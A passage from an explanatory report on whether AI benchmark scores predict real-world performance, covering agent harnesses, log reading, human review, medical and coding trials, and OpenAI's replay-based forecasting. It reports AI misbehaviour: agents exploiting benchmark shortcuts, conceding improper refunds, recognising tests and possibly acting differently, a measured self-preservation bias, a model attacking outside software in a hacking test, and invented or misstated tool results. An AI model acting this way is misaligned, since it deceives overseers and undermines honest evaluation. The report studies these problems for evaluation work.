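Other settings made less difference. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test with 198 questions. Most developers' own GPQA scores also closely matched Epoch's independent results. On the agent benchmark τ-bench, however, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one. Harness effects are therefore a much bigger concern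 for agents than for models that answer multiple-choice questions.

The budget for each task is also part of the harness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which success kept rising with the amount of text a model could process, up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). A retailer that stops its agent after a few thousand tokens to save money can't count on matching the score from a test without that limit. To avoid differences between the test and actual use, it would have to test the agent with the harness, provider and budget it will use after launch.

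### Reading the logs as well as the scores

A score of 90% looks the same whether the agent understood the policy, copied the answers or benefited from a weak grader. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should also read the logs, which record what an agent received, what it did and how the grader judged the result. They recommend that evaluators first decide which behaviour to look for and check that the logs are complete. Evaluators should then write a precise rule for identifying the behaviour and compare its results with human judgement. Finally, they should check whether the behaviour is linked to success or failure, because cheating doesn't inflate the score if agents cheat only on tasks they fail anyway.

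Besides errors in the answer keys, the τ-bench logs revealed that agents that failed equally often failed in different ways. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Gemini's failures would mostly leave the retailer with unresolved requests, while GPT-4 Turbo's would more often lead it to pay money it shouldn't have.

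Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some agents would probably fail catastrophically with real customers who push back. Their study used thirteen tasks, which is too few to support a forecast that strong, and it didn't track any agent after deployment.

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections. One is that better benchmarks would make reading logs unnecessary. They reply that agents keep finding shortcuts nobody anticipated, such as the version history in SWE-bench. Another is that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. They respond that a benchmark is supposed to predict later performance, and a shortcut may not exist outside the test. Cursor's experiment, if Hyrax reports it correctly, shows that this problem affects some successes but not most.

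The hardest objection to dismiss is that reading long logs requires another language model, which also makes mistakes. In the paper's own data, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified by hand and 12 that they considered sound. The researchers themselves disagreed with the earlier auditors, who work at Amazon, about nine tasks. A language model is therefore useful for deciding which logs people should read, but its count of errors isn't dependable enough to correct a score.

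### From a pass rate to usable work

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of programming tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the passing changes. The share of usable work is

(pass rate × acceptable share of passes) + (failure rate × acceptable share of failures).

If every failure is unusable, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 40%. If a fifth of the failures are good changes that the tests rejected, it gives 44%.

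METR assumed that the second part was zero. As a check, its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found valid work for only one of the 27 problems they covered, though METR hadn't picked these changes at random. OpenAI's audit suggests that wrong rejections are more common. But suppose the tests had wrongly failed the agents on every flawed problem, 16% of the total, and maintainers would have accepted those changes as often as the ones that passed. Acceptance before the adjustment would then rise by only about 6 points, while the gap is 35 points.

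The factor of one half is close to METR's average, but METR's data support more than one value. Reviewers accepted about 39% of passing changes as they stood, or 58% after the adjustment for strict reviewers. If an agent passes 80% of the tests, about 31% or 46% of its work is usable. A buyer estimating how many changes its own reviewers will approve needs the unadjusted figure.

The factor also depends on the model. METR calculated each model's 50% time horizon twice, once with the automatic tests grading the work and once with the maintainers grading it.

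| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstated the horizon by a factor of two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, and by about 20 for GPT-5. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the problems take people similar amounts of time. Even so, applying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's factor to GPT-5 would have predicted a horizon of about 20 minutes instead of two.

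The average adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. All three are well-known Python projects with public code, so the gap for a bank's private software could easily fall outside that range. The factor can also change over time, and the newest model in METR's study is now a year old. Developers may train models to write cleaner code, and maintainers who receive more AI-written changes may become stricter or more lenient.

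If a new model raises the pass rate from 80% to 90%, applying the old factor gives an estimate of 45% usable work. The true figure would be 63% if the model also writes better code and maintainers accept 70% of its passing changes, or 36%, lower than before, if they accept only 40%. To find out, a company could have its own developers review 100 randomly chosen passing changes. If they accept half, the company would know the acceptable share to within about 10 points and the usable share of all tasks to within about 9. The retailer could do the same by having experienced staff read 100 conversations that its grader passed, and then some that it failed.

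## How users and organisations change the result

Even if experienced staff would approve most of an agent's work, its results in deployment also depend on the people who use it and check its work. A customer may leave out a decisive fact, misread a correct answer, or follow a wrong one because it sounds confident. Staff can catch the agent's mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. A score for the model alone doesn't measure these effects, so it can overestimate or underestimate what people and the model achieve together.

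### How much a human reviewer adds

Suppose every request to the retailer needs a yes or a no, such as whether to pay a refund, and a member of staff decides each one separately from the agent. If both are wrong, the customer gets the wrong decision. If only one is wrong, someone has to settle the disagreement. Therefore

combined failure rate = P(both wrong) + P(exactly one wrong) × (share of disagreements settled wrongly).

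Let the agent and the reviewer each get 10% of decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of requests. But requests that are hard for the agent may also be hard for a human reviewer, just as they may be for a second model. Take the earlier mix of 80% simple and 20% complex requests, on which the agent errs 2% and 42% of the time, and suppose the reviewer does too. Each still errs on 10% overall, but both are wrong on

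0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%.

The table shows the combined failure rate, which depends on how the errors overlap and how well the staff settle disagreements.

| Errors of agent and reviewer | All disagreements settled correctly | Four in five | Half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.0% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Concentrated in the complex requests | 3.6% | 6.1% | 10% |
| On exactly the same requests | 10% | 10% | 10% |

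The agent alone would make 5,000 wrong decisions a month. Review could reduce that to 500 in the best case, but only to about 3,100 if the agent and the reviewer both do poorly on complex requests and staff settle one in five of their disagreements wrongly.

A more accurate agent is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the agent errs on only 2% of requests, the reviewer still errs on 10%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 11.6% of requests, and the agent is right in most of those cases. Staff would have to settle more than about 85% of the disagreements correctly for review to improve on the agent alone.

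This may help explain the results of two medical studies cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In the other, doctors who used a language model for diagnosis did only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone outperformed both groups.

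### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and their co-authors, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran a trial with people who had no medical expertise. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, choosing each group to resemble the national population. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

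The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind their choice, until each group had produced 600 responses.

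Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, without a human user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but was significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. So people gained no measurable benefit from models that did well alone, and may have been better off with a search engine.

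About half of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in only seven of those did the participant mention further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

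The rest of the loss came afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some participants caught errors and steered the conversation away from them, and one seemed to withhold information to test the model's suggestions later.

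The ranking of the models may also change in conversation. Of the three, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when working alone but the best when talking to participants, although the margins of error (about 6 points) are too wide to confirm the reversal.

### Whether benchmarks or simulated users could have predicted this

Bean and colleagues tested two ways of forecasting the human results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' score on the matching scenario. The scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

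The other method replaced each participant with the language model GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, talked to one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for the course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

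This is a concern for the retailer, because a language model also simulates the customers in its benchmark. An agent that handles simulated customers well may not cope with a real customer who forgets to mention a second order. But the experiment covered only 30 combinations, and all the simulated patients came from one model with one set of instructions. It shows that a standard simulation failed in this case, and a simulator adjusted to match records of real customers might do better.

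The trial has other limits. The participants weren't ill, and reading about a symptom is different from having it. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them will do better. They also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped the models from responding in time. This is reasonable in a study of advice, but in a real service those cases would count as failures.

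Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting but may not show the outcome. For example, the unsafe responses that Bengio and colleagues cite from more than 300,000 real medical interactions may not show whether patients were harmed. People in the Oxford trial failed to pass on about half of the good suggestions, so real patients probably ignore some of the bad ones too. To estimate how many patients are harmed, researchers would have to find out what each person did after reading the response.

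### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o helped clinicians in Kenya, although it didn't help the public in the Oxford trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool checks the patient's record in the background each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read. For serious concerns it opens a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

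Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The analysis included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, and covered about 39,600 visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025. (The paper's headline figure is 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors who didn't know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

The table shows results from the main period, which began on 1 March. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, and together these imply the error rates in the last two columns.

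| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Implied rate without the tool | Implied rate with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every type, but the doctors who rated their visits still found a treatment error in about half of them. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The doctors judged the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in taking the history, could reflect better notes instead of better care.

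The organisation strongly influenced the result. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the tool would have raised them for colleagues who couldn't see it. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier tests hadn't shown. They made it faster, adjusted its instructions, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved serious alerts then fell to 20%.

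Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower in the main period. The model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, so testing it alone could not have predicted this change. However, the study can't separate the effects of coaching and the technical improvements, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

The study didn't show that patients became healthier. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Korom and colleagues had this information for only 39% of visits and acknowledge that the study was too small to detect such an effect. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (8% compared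 with 12%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

Penda reviewed 12 safety reports and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In one case, an infant died after the tool had raised several serious alerts, but this was early in the rollout and the clinician may never have seen them. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so a busy clinic would have to weigh making fewer errors against seeing fewer patients. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

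Two differences may explain why GPT-4o helped in Nairobi but not in the Oxford trial. AI Consult read the record directly, so nobody had to decide which symptoms to mention, and its users had the training to judge its advice. But the two studies set different tasks and measured different things, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

### Experienced programmers and their tools

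Expertise doesn't guarantee a gain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could be done with AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

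Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down and the AI couldn't use. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative and warn that new projects or unfamiliar code could give a different result. METR (2025) was more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down. A survey of the retailer's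 staff is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent saves time.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

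METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

For example, suppose AI halves the time for 30% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all tasks take equally long by hand. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer keeps every task that AI would speed up out of the trial, the trial measures no saving. Time was also harder to measure than in the first trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that its data are only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

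Completing tasks faster may not lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased releases. We would expect this if review, testing and decisions about what to build limit how often a team can release. A retailer whose agent drafts replies twice as fast would see a similar pattern if a manager still had to approve each one.

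### When a model's own score is too high or too low

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) reviewed 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law, and found three recurring failures. In "proxy displacement", evaluators measure something convenient in place of what matters. For example, one healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate their medical needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In "temporal collapse", evaluators mistake good results with AI's help for lasting ability, as when students complete more assignments but can't do the work unaided. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides poor results for certain groups or places.

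These categories are useful as a checklist, but the review can't show how common the failures are. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they searched for cases, and they describe their examples as systems that scored well but failed at what mattered in use. This selection leaves out systems that worked as well as their scores suggested, or better. Some entries, such as laboratory research on memory, aren't deployments, and Mondal and Bhardwaj give the number of cases variously as 28, 25 and 24.

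Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to measure a system's utility as the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before.

A person's performance with the system can be compared with their ability before they ever used it, or with their ability without it at the same moment. The choice matters in the Nairobi study, where the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it. This suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes. To find out whether they had gained a lasting skill, Penda would have to take the tool away and test them again.

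They also recommend comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the trials described here, only the Oxford one tested all three. The Nairobi study and METR's trials compared people with and without AI, which shows whether the AI helped but not how much better or worse people using it did than the AI alone.

A model's score is likely to be too high when the test supplies information that users would have to provide, or when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Both were true in the Oxford trial. The retailer's customers may also leave out details, though the agent can find some of them by looking up the order.

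A benchmark score can understate a system's reliability in use when people can easily recognise a mistake and correct it before it does harm. AI Consult missed many errors, and doctors found a treatment error in 34% of the visits in which the tool's last check of the treatment was green. It could still reduce errors, because clinicians acted on some of the problems it did find. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a code change but left out tests or documentation. A strict grader would fail such work, although a developer might finish it quickly. Users can also raise the success rate by giving the system only the tasks it does well.

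The retailer can find out which of these effects is stronger by randomly assigning each request to the agent alone, to staff alone, or to staff who see the agent's proposed answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 10% to 6%, it would need about 720 requests in each group, or roughly 2,200 in all, which is less than two days of traffic. If it assigned each staff member to one group, as Penda did, it would need more requests, because the same person's decisions tend to be similar.

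## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

The retailer has records of what customers have asked its current agent, so it can test the new one without using live requests. It could have the new agent write replies to those customers, without sending them, and count the failures. OpenAI has tested this method on its own models. One attraction is that real conversations don't look like a test, so they should reduce evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently.

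### Recognising a test

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by giving a second copy of the model full records of GPT-5.2's work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

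A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of test awareness. They looked for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or supervise it.

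| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
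| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

One test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, accounts for almost all of the 26.8% and supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming records. In most of the other scheming tests, the figure was 4% or lower. In the comments on the paper's forum version, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggests that real conversations showed slightly more awareness than replayed ones because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which presumably happens more often in real use.

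Recognition biases a test only if it also changes behaviour. If the requests are otherwise the same, the test's failure rate differs from the rate in use by

A model may fail at a different rate when it suspects a test, which would bias a forecast made by replaying real conversations. If suspicion affects the failure rate equally in the test and in use, and the two settings are otherwise alike, the forecast failure rate minus the real one equals (share recognised in the test − share recognised in use) × (failure rate when the model suspects a test − failure rate when it doesn't).

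Suppose the retailer's agent issues a wrong refund on 0.1% of requests when it suspects a test and on 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 99% of benchmark tasks and 5% of real requests, its failure rate is 0.11% on the benchmark and 0.96% in real use. If suspicion didn't change the agent's behaviour, the benchmark would be unbiased, however easily the agent recognised it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

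To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a model trained to produce a marker in its output when it appears to be in a test. The marker became more common when the instructions described the situation as an evaluation, and almost disappeared when they said it was not one. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because deployed models can also be evaluated. The experiment shows that recognising a test can control behaviour, but the researchers had trained this model to make that link.

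Other researchers alter a model's internal activations to make it less aware that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which this made a model's outputs more like those it produces in deployment. The paper also warns that attempts to detect awareness from activations may detect the format of a prompt instead.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that models were hiding a bias from their testers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed a bias toward its own preservation in 33.2% of cases. If it had been hiding more of this bias, suppressing its awareness of being tested should have raised the figure. Instead, the figure fell to between 22% and 27%, both when the researchers suppressed this awareness and when they tried to increase it. The drop in both cases suggests that the intervention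 disturbed the model in some other way or that the results were noisy, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model was hiding bias.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may act carelessly when it thinks nothing is real. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its newest model, describes a possible example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified the details that gave this away. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the test overstates the danger.

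Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The publication Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them.

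### Deployment simulation step by step

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It has six steps:

1. The developer randomly samples users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
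4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and then freezes the graders, which are language models with written instructions for identifying each kind.
5. The share of replies that a grader marks as a failure becomes the forecast for that failure.
6. After release, the same graders measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model.

The retailer would keep the message from the customer with the broken kettle, delete the old agent's answer and let the new agent write another.

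Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half were with GPT-5.4. They used GPT-5 to grade the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and the other nine were mostly about honesty, such as inventing search results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

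The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from enterprise customers and from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A retailer's customer service agent would be one of those products, so the measured accuracy doesn't apply to it directly.

### What the forecasts predicted well

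Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasting methods. The first uses difficult prompts, which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already reports scores on these before a release, but only for harmful content. The second assumes that each type of failure will be as common with the new model as with the old one.

Across the three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts were on extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Replay was right in all four, and difficult prompts were right in two.

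For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and difficult prompts nine times. Judging the method on large changes is reasonable because developers care more about them, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Selecting them afterwards also biases the comparison against assuming that rates stay the same, because it leaves out the cases where that assumption was nearly right.

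Over all 60 combinations of a failure and a release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only the old rates would also get the order mostly right. We can check this for GPT-5.4 with the rates Williams and colleagues published.

| GPT-5.4, 20 kinds of failure | Replay | Unchanged rates |
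| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with actual rates, logarithmic scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | a factor of 1.5 | a factor of 1.5 |
| Largest error | a factor of 21 | a factor of 5 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

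Unlike old failure rates, replay can reveal new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues infer that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more than about three times in 100,000 conversations. They assume the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is the only real example that tests this assumption, and it was fairly common.

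### The preregistered comparisons

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance how they would compare the methods. If a failure occurs *K* times in *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*.

A lower score is better, because it means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. They averaged the scores over all the failures. The *p*-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would favour replay by at least as much as the real result did.

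| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than unchanged rates | *p*-value | Better than difficult prompts | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March 2026, before the measurement period | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final version, corrected after the team saw outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

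In the final version, replay forecast failure rates significantly better than difficult prompts did, but not better than assuming unchanged rates. The April forecasts came from an improved replay process. The final version corrects two mistakes that had made replay look better, one in the difficult-prompt forecasts and one in GPT-5.2's recorded rate of fabricated facts. The team made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the 0.047 result as confirmation. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they were not significantly better than either alternative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports the favourable comparison for large changes but not the unfavourable test.

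A few common failures largely decided the comparison with unchanged rates.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting facts it believes to be false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
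| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly. However, its forecast for fabricated facts was so low that it cancelled this advantage over using the old rate, and calculator hacking made replay's overall result worse still. Concealed uncertainty barely changed, so the old rate was an excellent forecast, while replay was off by more than a third. Williams and colleagues give the same general explanation, that many rates stayed similar from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and that replay's own biases matter most when little has changed.

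The comparison with difficult prompts has a different weakness, because the team had to convert scores on those prompts into failure rates in real use. For each type of failure, they fitted a line to results from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. Replay's advantage in the test came almost entirely from non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism, so part of it reflects the difficulty of converting scores into rates.

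### Two sources of error

A replay forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast/actual rate = (rate on old conversations/rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations/actual rate).

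The first two rates come from replay with the new model, so the first fraction measures the effect of changed conversations and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. If the fractions are 2 and 0.5, the forecast is right only because the two errors happen to cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference. The source of the errors is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

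Changes in conversations may be a larger problem for other releases. Failure rates typically varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next. Not all of this variation came from users, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. The team had sampled conversations from a long period, and now thinks that sampling only the most recent ones might have worked better.

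The retailer could measure the effect of the environment before launch by replaying the current agent's past conversations with that same agent. If the replay shows 20 wrong refunds and the records show 40, the replay misses half of them. The retailer could then compare the new agent's replayed rate with the current agent's replayed rate instead of its actual rate. If the new agent made 30 wrong refunds in the replay, the forecast would be a rise of 50%, from 40 to 60. This comparison cancels out the replay's bias only if the replay distorts both agents' results by the same factor.

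### Simulated tools for coding agents

Most of the retailer's conversations involve tools, which make replay harder. If the new agent orders a refund during the replay, the payment system must not send the money, but the agent needs a believable response before it can continue. The database has also changed since the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this problem in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees by having a second language model simulate the tools. This model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. For some commands, it could run the code in the copy and return the real result.

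To measure how realistic the simulation was, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so a different judge might notice flaws that it missed. More direct evidence for the method is that when the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

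The tasks came from the part of the traffic where OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The retailer would similarly need to know what its order database contained when each customer wrote. If the database stores only current balances, the new agent might see a refund that the old agent had already paid, and correctly refuse to pay it again.

### Public conversations as a substitute

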